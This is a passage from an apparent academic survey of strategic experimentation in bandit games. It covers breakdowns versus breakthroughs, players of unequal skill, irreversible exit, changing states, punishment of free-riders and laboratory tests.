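Turn-taking also makes shirking less attractive. When all players divide their time, a player who shirks slows the fall in the belief, which leaves the others less pessimistic, so they experiment more than they otherwise would. Under turn-taking, shirking stops the belief from falling at all, so the shirker has to wait longer for the next player to take over.

When successes are inconclusive, the burden of experimentation cannot fall as unevenly as it does on Ann in the conclusive game. Everyone has the same payoff after a conclusive success, so one player can bear most of the burden beforehand. Payoffs may differ after an inconclusive success, and Keller and Rady show that the last experimenter's payoff must then be at least as high as anyone else's. Otherwise, a player with more to gain from a success would want to continue when the last experimenter stopped.

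This raises the possibility of rewarding the last player to experiment. Keller and Rady calculated six two-player equilibria that give this player progressively more after a success. The reward makes the player continue to a slightly lower belief, which raises the average payoff near the belief at which experimentation stops. But the other player's threshold for joining in rises by about five times as much, and the average payoff falls at more optimistic beliefs. Both players still do better than in the symmetric equilibrium in four of the six cases. In the two most unequal, the other player does worse at some beliefs.

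In one of these equilibria, over a small range of beliefs, a player who is experimenting alone becomes better off as the belief that the arm is good falls. Keller and Rady call this the *anticipation effect*. A lower belief means that the other player will take over sooner, and the gain from free-riding sooner outweighs the loss from the arm being less likely to be good.

### Players of different skill

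With identical players, the theory shows that somebody has to experiment last but doesn't determine who. Das, Klein and Schmid (2020), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, determine who experiments last when there are two unequal players and breakthroughs are conclusive. On a good risky arm, the stronger player has successes at rate 1 and the weaker one at a lower rate λ₂, as when a large oil company drills next to a firm with inferior equipment. The weaker player still prefers a good risky arm to the safe one.

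In every Markov perfect equilibrium, the stronger player is the last to stop experimenting, and does so at the same belief as when playing alone. The weaker player cannot be the last, because a player who finds oil more slowly gains less from each day of drilling and would give up at a higher belief.

There is always an equilibrium in which the weaker player uses a cutoff. The stronger player can use one too only if the gap in skill is large enough. Ann gave up her cutoff because she wanted to watch Ben when he started to experiment. If Ben is much slower than her, watching him teaches her little, and she prefers to keep experimenting. Das and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with two cutoffs exists exactly when λ₂ is at or below some critical value.

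The gap need not be large. With the payoffs of the conclusive example, the critical value is about 0.95, so it is enough for the weaker player to be 5 per cent slower. The result that no cutoff equilibrium exists is therefore fragile in this example, since it depends on the players being almost equally good. If λ₂ is 0.8, the two-cutoff equilibrium compares with other policies as follows:

| | Stronger player stops at | Weaker player stops at |
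|---|---|---|
| Each player alone | 0.333 | 0.481 |
| Equilibrium with two cutoffs | 0.333 | 0.555 |
| Planner | 0.278 | 0.502 |

The planner makes the stronger player keep experimenting longer than in equilibrium, because a success would also benefit the weaker one. The weaker player free-rides between 0.502 and 0.555, where the planner would have both players experiment.

If the players are closer to equal, the weaker one can still use a cutoff, but the stronger one has to pause and watch just above that cutoff. The stronger player returns to the risky arm when the weaker one stops.

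All these equilibria end at the same belief and involve the same total amount of experimentation, counting an hour of the weaker player's work as λ₂ hours of the stronger player's. They differ only in speed. When an equilibrium with two cutoffs exists, it gives the highest total payoff of all. More frequent swaps always help identical players learn faster, but they need not help here because they can give more of the work to the weaker player.

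Das and colleagues find the same pattern when the players differ only in how fast they learn, or only in how much a good arm pays them. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) extend it to players with equal skill but different safe payoffs. Again, an equilibrium with two cutoffs exists only if the difference in safe payoffs is large enough, and the player with the better safe option then experiments less. They suggest this is one reason innovations often come from start-ups rather than established market leaders, who have more to give up.

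## Bad news that arrives in jumps

Aircraft makers have tried to replace nickel–cadmium batteries with lighter lithium-ion ones. After the new batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787 Dreamliner, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350. Keller and Rady use this case to introduce the game in *Breakdowns*. The old battery is the safe arm, with a known cost per unit of time. The new one is the risky arm, which costs nothing until it fails. Each maker sees every maker's failures and tries to keep its own costs low.

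The numbers below continue the earlier example of conclusive breakdowns, in which a bad machine fails at rate 1, each failure costs 2, the safe machine costs 1 per unit of time, and the discount rate is 1.

### Working down from full use

The first failure proves that the machine is bad and ends the game. Until then, the players' belief that it is good can only rise, so a player's expected payoff at any belief depends on what the group will do at higher beliefs. Keller and Rady therefore solve the game from high beliefs downwards, whereas with conclusive breakthroughs one starts at the belief where experimentation stops and works upwards.

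Optimistic players all use the risky machine until it fails, which is also the planner's plan. With five players, this plan has an expected cost of (7/6)(1 − p) for each. A player is willing to join four others in using the risky machine if this cost is at most 1 − 4c(p), where c(p) = 1 − 2p is the extra expected current cost of the risky machine. The two sides are equal at the belief p = 5/11, or about 0.455, where a player whose opponents all experiment is indifferent about joining them.

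Every Markov perfect equilibrium is therefore efficient at beliefs above 0.455, including those just below 1/2, where the risky machine costs more today than the safe one. Players who start in this range stay in it until a failure proves that the risky machine is bad. With breakthroughs, even players who are all experimenting full-time expect less than the planner's payoff, because they will cut back too early if no success comes.

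Below 0.455, players who behave alike divide their time. With N players, the condition that each is indifferent gives an expected cost of

u(p) = 2 − p·{3 − ln[(N + 1)/N] − ln[p/(1 − p)]}.

Experimentation starts at the belief where this equals 1, the cost of the safe machine. In the example, the cutoffs are:

| Number of players | Efficient cutoff | Lower cutoff in equilibrium | Upper cutoff in equilibrium |
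|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.284 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.143 | 0.258 | 0.455 |
| very many | near 0 | near 0.241 | near 0.5 |

With five players, the encouragement effect here moves the cutoff about two-fifths of the way from the lone learner's to the planner's. In the earlier examples, it moved the cutoff less than a fifth of the way on the Brownian arm with the same average payoffs, and not at all with conclusive breakthroughs.

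Free-riding now delays the start of experimentation instead of drawing out its end. At a belief of 0.30, the five players together experiment as much as 0.31 full-time players would, at 0.35 as much as 0.85, and at 0.40 as much as 1.81. If nothing fails, their belief takes about 0.70 units of time to rise from 0.30 to 0.455, where they all experiment full-time, compared with 0.13 if a planner directed the five.

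The mistakes are also different. Once a group starts, it never gives up a good machine, and it uses a bad one for an average of one unit of time in total before the first failure, regardless of how many players there are or how slowly they experiment. But five players who start with a belief of 0.20 never try the machine, although a planner would have all five use it.

### Silence as good news

Encouragement can arise when breakdowns are conclusive, even though a breakdown does not bring the others back. A spell without a breakdown raises the belief, which makes the others more likely to experiment, and it leaves some doubt for their experiments to resolve. Keller and Rady describe such a spell as inconclusive good news. A conclusive breakthrough brings the others back but provides no encouragement, because it leaves nothing to learn from them.

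Suppose four of five players act like lone learners and start experimenting only when the belief reaches 1/3. The fifth would then be willing to start alone at about 0.253, because a short spell without a failure would raise the belief to 1/3 and the other four would join.

Keller and Rady prove that the effect exists by supposing that the symmetric group started only at the lone learner's cutoff. Each member would be indifferent there for the same reason as the lone learner, so their expected costs would begin to fall at the same rate as the belief rose. But a lone learner's expected cost falls in a straight line while a group member's falls ever more slowly, so just above the cutoff the member would expect higher costs than the lone learner. This is impossible, because any member can ignore the others and act as a lone learner would.

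Keller and Rady suggest that the makers would experiment with the new battery sooner if they could learn from one another, even without a race to be first. In the model, learning from others affects whether firms start more than when they start. The belief does not change while nobody uses the risky machine, so firms that are too pessimistic to start today never will.

### Turning down free information

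In the symmetric equilibrium, players may be better off without some free information. Two players with a belief of 0.35 each expect to save 0.125 relative to the safe machine. A free signal that moves the belief to 0.30 or 0.40 with equal probability would reduce this expected saving to 0.116, the average of 0.033 at 0.30 and 0.200 at 0.40, so they should refuse it.

A player deciding alone could never lose from such a signal. Here, the signal also changes how much the partner experiments, and the harm when bad news makes the partner experiment less outweighs the benefit when good news makes the partner experiment more. With conclusive breakthroughs, by contrast, free information never hurts the players in the symmetric equilibrium.

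Only small pieces of information do harm. A signal that revealed the state would save each player 0.35 on average. Watching the machine also remains worthwhile, because it either makes the players slightly more confident that the machine is good or makes them certain that it is bad, and they would not refuse that gamble.

### The pioneer does better than the spectator

In the breakthrough game of Keller and colleagues, taking turns beats dividing time on average. To see what changes with breakdowns, let Ann and Ben again use one machine at a time. The most unequal of their equilibria is:

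| Belief | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.400 | risky machine | risky machine |
| 0.301 to 0.400 | safe machine | risky machine |
| 0.263 to 0.301 | risky machine | safe machine |
| below 0.263 | safe machine | safe machine |

Time now runs up the table, so Ann goes first. Their expected savings relative to the safe machine are:

| Belief | Symmetric pair, each | Ann | Ben | Average of Ann and Ben |
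|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.021 |
| 0.30 | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0 | 0.047 |
| 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.119 |
| 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Taking turns is better at pessimistic beliefs, where it starts experimentation earlier, but the symmetric pair does better at beliefs between about 0.33 and 0.40. Just below 0.40, both symmetric players experiment almost full-time, while Ann and Ben use only one risky machine between them. Keller and Rady prove that, for any number of players, the symmetric equilibrium has this advantage just below the belief at which everyone experiments full-time.

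It does not have this advantage with breakthroughs, because the belief then moves down towards the range where symmetric players almost stop experimenting. The prospect of this slowdown lowers their payoffs even at more optimistic beliefs. With breakdowns, the slow range comes first, and players do not return to it after leaving.

At a belief of 0.28, Ben gains nothing from Ann's experimenting, while she gains 0.043, even though she is the one experimenting when it sacrifices the most immediate payoff. Her experimenting can help him only if nothing fails and the belief reaches 0.301. At that point he has to take over, but he is just indifferent between the two machines, so the chance of reaching that belief is worth nothing to him.

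Ann would not start at 0.28 if she were alone, because her expected cost would be 1.08, which is above the safe machine's. Her expected cost falls to 0.9575 because Ben will take over. Her spell of experimentation is also short, lasting at most 0.19 units of time without a failure, while Ben's lasts 0.44.

Ann and Ben could share the work more equally by swapping roles more often, but their average cost would stay the same because one of them would still experiment full-time over the same range. With three or more players, more frequent swaps do reduce average costs and let the group start at a lower belief. But Keller and Rady show that the group's starting belief stays above the planner's by at least some fixed amount, however evenly the group shares the work. Ever shorter rounds don't extend the range here, although they let players almost reach the planner's cutoff when breakthroughs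 are conclusive.

### If a good machine can fail too

When good machines also fail occasionally, the cutoffs have no closed-form solution. One also cannot find them by starting from full use and working down, because players may keep experimenting at the lower belief that follows a failure.

Keller and Rady instead start at a trial value for the lower cutoff and follow the equilibrium condition up to more optimistic beliefs. If the trial value is wrong, the resulting cost eventually becomes higher than a lone learner's or lower than the planner's. They prove that exactly one trial value avoids both.

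The game therefore still has a single symmetric equilibrium. As the belief rises, players go from using only the safe machine to dividing their time between the two machines, and then to using only the risky one. The equilibrium's lower cutoff is always strictly between the planner's and the lone learner's, so the encouragement effect is still present. Players might also still refuse a small piece of free information, at least if good machines fail rarely enough.

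Asymmetric equilibria are much harder to find. If Ann and Ben have different prospects at some belief, their prospects also differ at every higher belief from which a failure could take them there. With inconclusive breakthroughs, one can avoid this problem by having players take turns only near the stopping belief, because a success could lead into that range only from beliefs so low that the group has already stopped. Keller and Rady outline a method for breakdowns but do not publish the details. For conclusive breakdowns only, they prove that the symmetric equilibrium sometimes beats taking turns and that the spectator can do worse than the pioneer.

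### Good and bad news compared

The numbers in this table are for five players in the two conclusive examples, whose single-agent and efficient cutoffs are the same.

| | Breakthroughs | Breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Belief during silence | falls | rises |
| How learning ends | players slow down as they approach the cutoff | at a failure, suddenly |
| Typical mistake | to give up a good arm | never to try a good arm |
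| Encouragement if one jump is conclusive | none | yes |
| Encouragement if it is not | yes | yes |
| Lowest belief at which the symmetric group experiments | 0.333 | 0.258 |
| Where players get the planner's payoff before any jump | nowhere above the stopping belief | above 0.455 |
| Effect of shirking on the others | they stay more optimistic and do more | they stay more pessimistic and do less |

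Hörner and Skrzypacz allow both conclusive breakthroughs and conclusive breakdowns in one model and show that the more frequent kind determines which way the belief moves while neither arrives. Bad news therefore keeps its advantages despite occasional breakthroughs if breakdowns are more frequent.

### When nobody can return to the risky arm

In *On Games of Strategic Experimentation*, Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille (2010) analyse a game between two firms, such as pharmaceutical firms working on related molecules, in which a firm that gives up cannot restart. Each firm's project is good or bad, and the two qualities may be positively or negatively correlated. Only a good project ever succeeds, so a firm's own success is always good news. A rival's success is good news if the correlation is positive and bad news if it is negative.

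Suppose first that results are public. If the correlation is negative, both firms stay only until the belief falls to the lone learner's cutoff. A firm at that cutoff is about to leave anyway, and a rival's success would only give it another reason to leave, so the chance to observe the rival adds nothing to the value of waiting.

If the correlation is positive, a rival's success could lead the firm to stay, and there are many equilibria in which both firms continue below a lone firm's cutoff. Suppose both projects have the same quality, the safe option is worth 1, a success is worth 4 from the moment it occurs, and the success rate and the discount rate are both 1. A lone firm would leave at a belief of 1/3. With two firms, any common exit belief between 1/4 and 1/3 can be an equilibrium, and a planner controlling both firms would stop at 1/4.

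Firms don't free-ride here because a firm that leaves cannot use anything its rival discovers later. The longer one firm stays, the more reason the other has to stay. This also explains why conclusive breakthroughs produce encouragement here but not in the game of Keller and colleagues, where a player can watch from the safe arm and come back after another player succeeds.

Bad news from others produces encouragement in *Breakdowns* but not under negative correlation, because beliefs move differently when no news arrives. In *Breakdowns*, users grow more optimistic about a machine the longer it runs without failures. Under negative correlation, a firm's own lack of success makes it more pessimistic about its project, and its rival's lack of success only slows this decline (or fully offsets it, if exactly one of the projects must be good), so the firm never becomes more optimistic by waiting.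 The encouragement in *Breakdowns* therefore comes more from the optimism that builds while no news arrives than from the fact that others' jumps are bad news.

If the firms see each other's decisions but not the results, the effect of correlation reverses. A rival's exit shows that it had no success, which is bad news under positive correlation and good news under negative correlation. Rosenberg and colleagues again find that firms leave at the lone learner's cutoff if that news is bad and stay beyond it if the news is good. In the published version, Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille (2013) add that equilibrium payoffs are higher when results are public.

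### When the state can change

A drug that works against a virus today may fail after the virus mutates. Khromenkova (2018), in a chapter of *Essays in Microeconomic Theory*, models this by letting the state change. The state is redrawn at random times, which arrive at rate φ and which the players do not see. After each redraw, the arm is good with probability π. A conclusive jump therefore reveals only the current state, and the belief moves towards π while nobody experiments.

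Stopping is then final only if π is below the efficient cutoff, p*. If π is above p*, the planner has players stop at each failure, wait for the belief to recover, and start again. The belief drops to zero after a failure, so the pause lasts (1/φ)·ln[π/(π − p*)]. With φ = 0.1, π = 0.5 and p* = 0.25, that is about 6.9 units of time. With breakthroughs and π above the cutoff, players also never stop for good, but instead of alternating in this way, they eventually experiment full-time, or part-time at the cutoff. There, the lack of breakthroughs lowers the belief exactly as fast as the chance that the state has improved raises it.

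If the state changes fast enough compared with the speed of learning, even a planner should ignore the value of information and use the myopic cutoff, however patient the players are. Self-interested players do the same, so the equilibrium is efficient.

At slower rates of change, the direction of news matters again. In an example with five players, the discount rate is 1, news arrives at rate 1, and the risky arm gains 1 relative to the safe arm if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad. News comes as breakthroughs, and the arm becomes permanently good at the first change. The planner is myopic if φ is above 2.5, but the players are myopic if φ is above 0.5. At φ = 1, the planner would experiment down to a belief of 0.378, while the players stop at 0.5. If φ is below 0.5, the players experiment below the myopic cutoff but stop where a lone learner would, so there is still no encouragement.

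Now suppose that news comes as breakdowns and that the arm becomes permanently bad at the first change. The planner is again myopic if φ is above 2.5. When φ is between about 2.18 and 2.5, the planner's cutoff is below the myopic one, but the equilibrium is still efficient. At φ = 2.3, for example, both the planner and the players use a cutoff of 0.471. At that belief, five experimenters learn just fast enough for the belief to rise while no breakdown occurs, but with four it would fall. If one player stopped experimenting, the whole group would therefore move towards stopping, so no player has a reason to free-ride.

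If φ is below 2.18, the players free-ride again and experiment full-time only when their belief is above 0.455, the same threshold as in the game with a fixed state.

The arm ends up good in one case and bad in the other, so the two are not fully comparable. Khromenkova proves that equilibria exist in both. For breakthroughs on an arm that becomes permanently bad, and for breakdowns on one that becomes permanently good, she finds equilibria only numerically.

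## Punishing free-riders: when the efficient amount can be reached

In a Markov perfect equilibrium, players' choices depend only on the belief, so they do not punish anyone for skipping an experiment. Companies that drill near each other for years would presumably notice who had stopped drilling, and might react. Hörner and colleagues study how much a group can experiment when its members can respond to each other's past behaviour. They find that free-riding need not reduce experimentation at all if the news has a Brownian part. If all the news comes in jumps, the result depends on how far a single success moves the belief.

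### Decisions at short intervals

Strategies that respond to past behaviour are hard to define in continuous time, because if two players each plan to react instantly to the other, their plans may not determine what happens. Hörner and colleagues therefore let players change arms only at times 0, D, 2D and so on, while payoffs and news keep arriving in between. They study what happens as the period length D shrinks towards zero.

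Their solution concept is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which, after every history, no player can gain by changing strategy, given the belief that follows from Bayes' rule. Most of their equilibria are also *strongly symmetric*, which means that all players act alike after every history. If only one player shirks, all players therefore suffer the same punishment.

In *Strongly Symmetric Equilibria in Bandit Games*, an earlier version that covers only jumps, Hörner, Klein and Rady (2018) prove that, as the periods shrink, no perfect Bayesian equilibrium gives the players a higher average payoff than the best strongly symmetric equilibrium, or a lower one than the worst. They acknowledge that it might seem easier to reward or punish one player than the whole group. But the amount of news is proportional to the number of experimenters, so the average payoff is highest when either everyone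 experiments or nobody does, and strongly symmetric equilibria can produce both.

### A rule with two phases

The players begin in a normal phase, in which everyone uses the risky arm when the belief is above a low cutoff and the safe arm when it is below. If one player deviates, the group enters a punishment phase in the next period, in which everyone uses the safe arm unless the belief is close to 1. If one player deviates during the punishment phase, it continues. Otherwise, a public random draw determines whether the group returns to the normal phase.

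The random return makes the players willing to carry out the punishment. When the belief is high enough that even a lone learner would experiment, a player would rather use the risky arm than wait on the safe one, so the prospect of a return has to compensate for waiting. The earlier example has five players, a discount rate of 1, and successes worth 1.5 that arrive at rate 1 on a good arm and 0.2 on a bad one. Under the best rule available in that example, the average wait would be about 0.9 units of time at a belief of 0.6 and about six units at 0.5. Below the lone learner's cutoff of 0.455, a player who expects no help from the others is content with the safe arm, so the punishment can last forever.

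As the periods shrink, the harshest possible punishment reduces each player's payoff to that of a lone learner. The payoff cannot go lower, because any player can ignore the others and experiment alone.

The threat increases a player's loss from shirking. On the earlier Brownian arm, at a belief of 0.25, an experiment costs 0.5 but is worth only about 0.103 to the player who runs it. If shirking ends all five players' experiments, the shirker saves 0.5 but loses about 0.52, so she does better to continue. Each player now compares the benefit of N experiments with the cost of one, as the planner does.

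This reasoning assumes that the shirker will also want to stop once the others have stopped. The threat that others will stop is a weaker deterrent if the shirker might soon become optimistic enough to experiment alone, and the kind of news determines how likely that is.

### Why Brownian news makes the threat effective

A player is most tempted to shirk when their belief is just above the group's low cutoff. Shirking for one period at that belief saves them an amount proportional to D.

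If the player takes part instead, Brownian news is about as likely to raise the belief as to lower it. After a rise, the group continues, and each member does better than on the safe arm. After a fall, everyone stops and receives the safe payoff. As long as the group's cutoff is above the planner's, the players' expected payoff has a kink at the cutoff, so the gain from a rise is not cancelled by a loss from a fall. The expected gain is therefore of a larger order than D, and Hörner and colleagues prove that it is at least proportional to D^(3/4).

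A player who shirks loses almost all of this. News from the other players' experiments may raise the belief a little, but it will almost certainly stay below the lone learner's cutoff, because the chance of reaching that cutoff within the period is at most proportional to D. Below the cutoff, the player has no reason to experiment alone.

If periods are 10,000 times shorter, the saving from shirking is 10,000 times smaller, but D^(3/4) is only 1,000 times smaller. The loss from shirking therefore outweighs the saving when periods are short enough. Hörner and colleagues conclude that, whenever the Brownian part of the payoff carries any information, the group can get as close as it likes to the planner's policy, for any discount rate and number of players. This result covers the game of Bolton and Harris, in which every Markov perfect equilibrium is inefficient.

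Even an almost uninformative stream is enough, but the weaker the stream, the shorter the periods have to be. If the five players with jumps at rates 1 and 0.2 also see a stream with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, a rough calculation suggests that they could keep experimenting down to a belief of 0.30 only if each period lasted no more than a few ten-thousandths of a unit of time. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a unit is 20 years, so each period could last at most a few days. With a stream a hundred times less informative, the limit would be less than an hour.

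### If all the news comes in jumps

Without a Brownian stream, a player just above the cutoff knows that the belief will fall below it unless somebody succeeds during the current period. If nobody succeeds, everyone stops whether or not someone shirked, so shirking can be punished only after a success. The chance of a success is proportional to the period length D. The saving from shirking and the expected loss from punishment are therefore both of order D, and shortening the periods no longer ensures that punishment deters shirking.

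The lowest cutoff that the group can sustain, p̂, is the belief at which the two are equal:

N·λ(p̂)·[V(j(p̂)) − s] − (N − 1)·λ(p̂)·[V₁(j(p̂)) − s] = r·c(p̂).

As before, λ(p) is the expected rate of successes and j(p) is the belief after a success. V is a player's payoff if everyone experiments full-time down to p̂, and V₁ is a lone learner's payoff. The first term is what a player expects from the successes of all N players if nobody shirks. The second is what a shirker still expects from the successes of the other N − 1, given that the others will then stop. The difference must cover the cost of the player's own experiment.

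In the five-player example, p̂ is 0.399. If all five players take part at that belief, they expect 2.6 successes per unit of time, each worth 0.27 to every player, for an expected benefit of 0.70 per player. A player who shirks still benefits from the other four players' successes, which arrive at a rate of 2.1 and are each worth 0.23 even to someone who has to continue alone, for an expected benefit of 0.48. Taking part therefore gains the player 0.22, which equals the cost of the experiment.

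The table compares this with other policies. The chance of abandoning a good arm is calculated for players who start at a belief of 1/2. The gain is each player's expected payoff minus the safe payoff, at a belief of 0.450.

| | Full-time use above | Experimentation stops at | Chance of abandoning a good arm | Gain at 0.450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone learner | 0.455 | 0.455 | 83% | 0 |
| Symmetric Markov equilibrium | 0.571 | 0.450 | 82% | 0 |
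| Best equilibrium with punishment | 0.399 | 0.399 | 66% | 0.028 |
| Planner | 0.270 | 0.270 | 37% | 0.053 |

Hörner and colleagues calculate that, at a belief of 0.450, punishment secures 52.5 per cent of what the players could gain from full cooperation. The players also no longer slow down as they approach the cutoff. Hörner and colleagues prove that, whenever a success leaves some doubt, experimentation continues to a lower belief in the best equilibrium than in the symmetric Markov one.

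### The jump-size condition

Five players cannot reach the planner's cutoff in this example because a single success raises the belief too much. At a belief of 0.270, a success raises it to 0.65, well above the 0.455 at which a lone learner stops. A player who shirked would therefore use the risky arm after someone else's success, even if everyone else had quit. The chance of such a success is worth about 0.18 per unit of time to the shirker, who gives up nothing. A player who takes part gets news worth 0.376 but gives up 0.376, for a net gain of zero, so shirking is better.

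The planner's cutoff is sustainable only if the second term in the equation for p̂ is zero. Hörner and colleagues show that this happens exactly when

j(p*_N) ≤ p*₁,

that is, when a success at the planner's cutoff does not lift the belief above the lone learner's. A shirker then has no use for anyone else's success and faces the same choice as the planner.

One can write the condition in odds, using the earlier cutoff formula. A success multiplies the odds by λ₁/λ₀, and the payoffs cancel, which leaves

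(λ₁/λ₀)·μ_N/(μ_N + 1) ≤ μ₁/(μ₁ + 1).

Whether a group can be efficient therefore depends on the news, the discount rate and the number of players, but not on the arms' payoffs.

The condition is easier to meet with more players, because the planner then stops at a lower belief, so the belief after a success is also lower and can stay below the lone learner's cutoff. With the example's news and a discount rate of 1, the condition first holds with fifteen players. The planner's cutoff is then 0.139, and a success there raises the belief only to 0.447.

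Patience also helps, but it is not always enough. Hörner and colleagues prove that the condition always fails if λ₀ is no more than λ₁/N. For very patient players, it holds exactly when a success multiplies the odds by less than N. In the example, a success multiplies the odds by five, so five players cannot be efficient however patient they are, while six can if they are patient enough. In a group of any given size, very impatient players cannot be efficient, because both cutoffs are then close to the myopic one and any success lifts the belief above it.

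Efficiency is easier to reach when successes are less informative. If successes arrive at rate 1 on a good arm and 0.5 on a bad one, each success only doubles the odds that the arm is good. Five players then fail the condition at a discount rate of 1 but meet it at a discount rate of 0.1.

The result resembles the folk theorems for repeated games, which show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any reasonable outcome. In a 2019 version of their paper, Hörner and colleagues explain that it differs because the efficient amount of experimentation depends on how patient the players are, and because beliefs do not return to where they started, whereas the situation in a repeated game does. With Brownian news, even impatient players can experiment efficiently.

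### One success that settles everything

Nobody can punish a free-rider after a conclusive success, because everyone then uses the risky arm. The equation for p̂ therefore reduces to the lone learner's condition, so punishment cannot lower the belief at which the group stops.

Punishment can still make the group experiment faster. In the earlier example with successes worth 2, the best equilibrium with punishment has all five players experiment full-time down to the cutoff of 1/3. Starting from a belief of 1/2, they reach the cutoff in 0.14 units of time, whereas the symmetric Markov group never quite reaches it. At a belief of 0.40, punishment raises each player's gain over the safe arm from 0.027 to 0.083, compared with 0.179 under the planner's policy.

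This case is harder to prove because no threat supports the last round of experimentation. If that round fails, the one before it might fail too, and so on up to much higher beliefs. Hörner and colleagues show that this unravelling stops close to the cutoff. There, the game has two symmetric equilibria in which players choose between the arms at random. At higher beliefs, the group can reward cooperation by moving to the better equilibrium and punish shirking by moving to the worse one. The range of beliefs where players have to randomise shrinks to nothing as the periods get shorter.

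### A conjecture about breakdowns

Hörner and colleagues exclude bad-news jumps from their proofs, but they expect punishment to work well in that case. In the earlier example of conclusive breakdowns, a planner would have five players start using the risky machine at a belief of 1/7, while a lone player would start only at 1/3.

When the belief is just above 1/7, it drops to zero if the machine fails during a short trial and rises very slightly if it does not. Either way, the belief stays far below 1/3, so a shirker abandoned by the others would not want to continue alone. The threat to stop is therefore as strong as it can be, whatever the news. Hörner and colleagues conjecture that a group can then get arbitrarily close to the efficient amount. If they are right, five aircraft makers with a belief of 0.20 would try the new battery, which they never do in the symmetric Markov equilibrium.

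They also discuss lump sums whose size carries information. With an informative Brownian stream, they expect efficiency to remain achievable even if some lump sums are bad news. If news comes only from lump sums, they suggest that efficiency is possible only if no lump sum received at the planner's cutoff raises the belief above the lone learner's cutoff. The possibility of a single very encouraging lump sum, however rare, would then rule out efficiency.

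### What the threat requires

These equilibria depend on all players seeing who uses which arm. If a company could pretend to drill, the others would not know when to start the punishment. The players also need a random event that they all observe to coordinate when the punishment ends.

The results hold only when periods are sufficiently short and all players choose simultaneously at equal intervals. Hörner and colleagues warn that other timing arrangements might give different results. In the 2018 version, they mention a game in which players move in alternate periods as a possible example.

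Efficient behaviour is also only one of many equilibria. At the same beliefs, the group could end up with only a lone learner's payoff, and the theory does not explain how players would settle on the better outcome. The punishment also hurts those who carry it out. After somebody has shirked, all the players would be better off if they agreed to forget it, but always doing so would remove the threat that deters shirking. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out gains for a player who changes plans alone, but not gains from a joint decision to forgive.

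The free-rider effect is still real. Hörner and colleagues compare their result with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players can cooperate even though each would gain today by defecting. Markov equilibria still help identify the temptation to free-ride, but they are a poor guide to what a group can achieve when its members remember the past.

### Two equilibria in the laboratory

With conclusive breakthroughs, the best equilibrium with punishment is simple to follow because everyone acts like a lone learner as long as nobody shirks. Turn-taking requires much more coordination, but it was closer to what people did in Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment.

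Hoelzemann and Klein recruited 100 people at a university in Sydney in 2017 and divided them into 20 pairs and 20 groups of three. Each group played six games. The safe option paid 10 points per second. The risky option had a 1/2 probability of being good. If it was good, it paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, and otherwise it paid nothing. Each game ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average, which has the same effect on incentives as discounting. Participants could switch between the options at any time and saw the other members' choices and payoffs.

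With these numbers, the myopic cutoff is 0.40 and a lone learner stops at 0.233. A planner would continue to 0.103 with two players and 0.054 with three. Half of the groups shared a risky option of the same quality, and the other half were control groups whose members could not learn from each other.

In the best equilibrium, people in both kinds of group should use the risky option all the time until the belief reaches 0.233. In any Markov equilibrium, by contrast, at least one member with something to learn from the others stays on the safe option over a range of beliefs just above 0.233. The main results were:

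| | Pairs, shared quality | Pairs, control | Threes, shared quality | Threes, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the risky option in that range | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Members who followed a single cutoff | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Time with exactly one member experimenting | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches per member and game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Average payoff in points | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

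The best equilibrium predicts no difference between shared quality and control in the first three rows, and the data clearly reject this prediction. People in the control groups, who had nothing to learn from others, mostly followed a cutoff, so an inability to follow one doesn't explain the difference.

Eye tracking confirmed that participants knew when the others' results mattered. In pairs, 39 per cent of fixations were on the partner's payoffs when the quality was shared and 14 per cent when it was not.

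The evidence for deliberate free-riding is less clear than the table suggests. People who shared a risky option used it less than the control groups even at optimistic beliefs, where everyone should use it whatever the others do. At those beliefs, pairs used it 68 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent in the control groups. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that participants meant to free-ride but misjudged when to begin. The gap with the control groups was significantly larger at beliefs where free-riding makes sense, but only for pairs.

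Beliefs were below 0.233 for more than a few seconds in only two of the six games. When beliefs were that low in those two games, pairs with a shared risky option still used it about half of the time, more than self-interested players should and less than a planner would want. The control pairs used the risky option even more, so Hoelzemann and Klein found no sign of an encouragement effect. Theory does not predict one when news is conclusive.

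The participants also had little to gain from finding the best equilibrium. Pairs could expect an average of 1,699 points per game in it, compared with about 1,690 in a Markov equilibrium and 1,621 for someone learning alone. A hundred points were worth one Australian dollar, so the best equilibrium paid only about ten cents more per game than the Markov equilibrium. The experiment shows that people take advantage of each other's results, but it is a weak test of whether they would use threats to sustain cooperation when the stakes are high. It also used conclusive breakthroughs, the kind of news with which threats achieve least. Hoelzemann and Klein propose experiments with inconclusive or Brownian news.

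In a 2018 version of their paper, Hoelzemann and Klein described their results as strong evidence for behaviour characteristic of Markov perfect equilibrium. In the published article, they more cautiously call the behaviour consistent with such equilibria. Hörner, Klein and their colleagues accept that Markov equilibrium may predict behaviour in this game reasonably well, but regard it as an open question why people avoided the simpler cutoff rule. Hoelzemann and Klein guess that people like the idea of taking turns.

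### Other tests of shared learning

In an earlier experiment, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016), two players had two periods in which to try a risky option. It was obvious who should experiment, because one player gave up less by doing so. According to *Be My Guinea Pig*, a working-paper version of the study, when only one player experimented in the first period, it was the predicted one at least 96 per cent of the time. People experimented too little overall, but they did respond to the chance to learn from the other player. Hoelzemann and Klein point out that participants did not know how likely the risky option was to be good, so their choices may partly reflect their guesses about those odds or a dislike of not knowing them.

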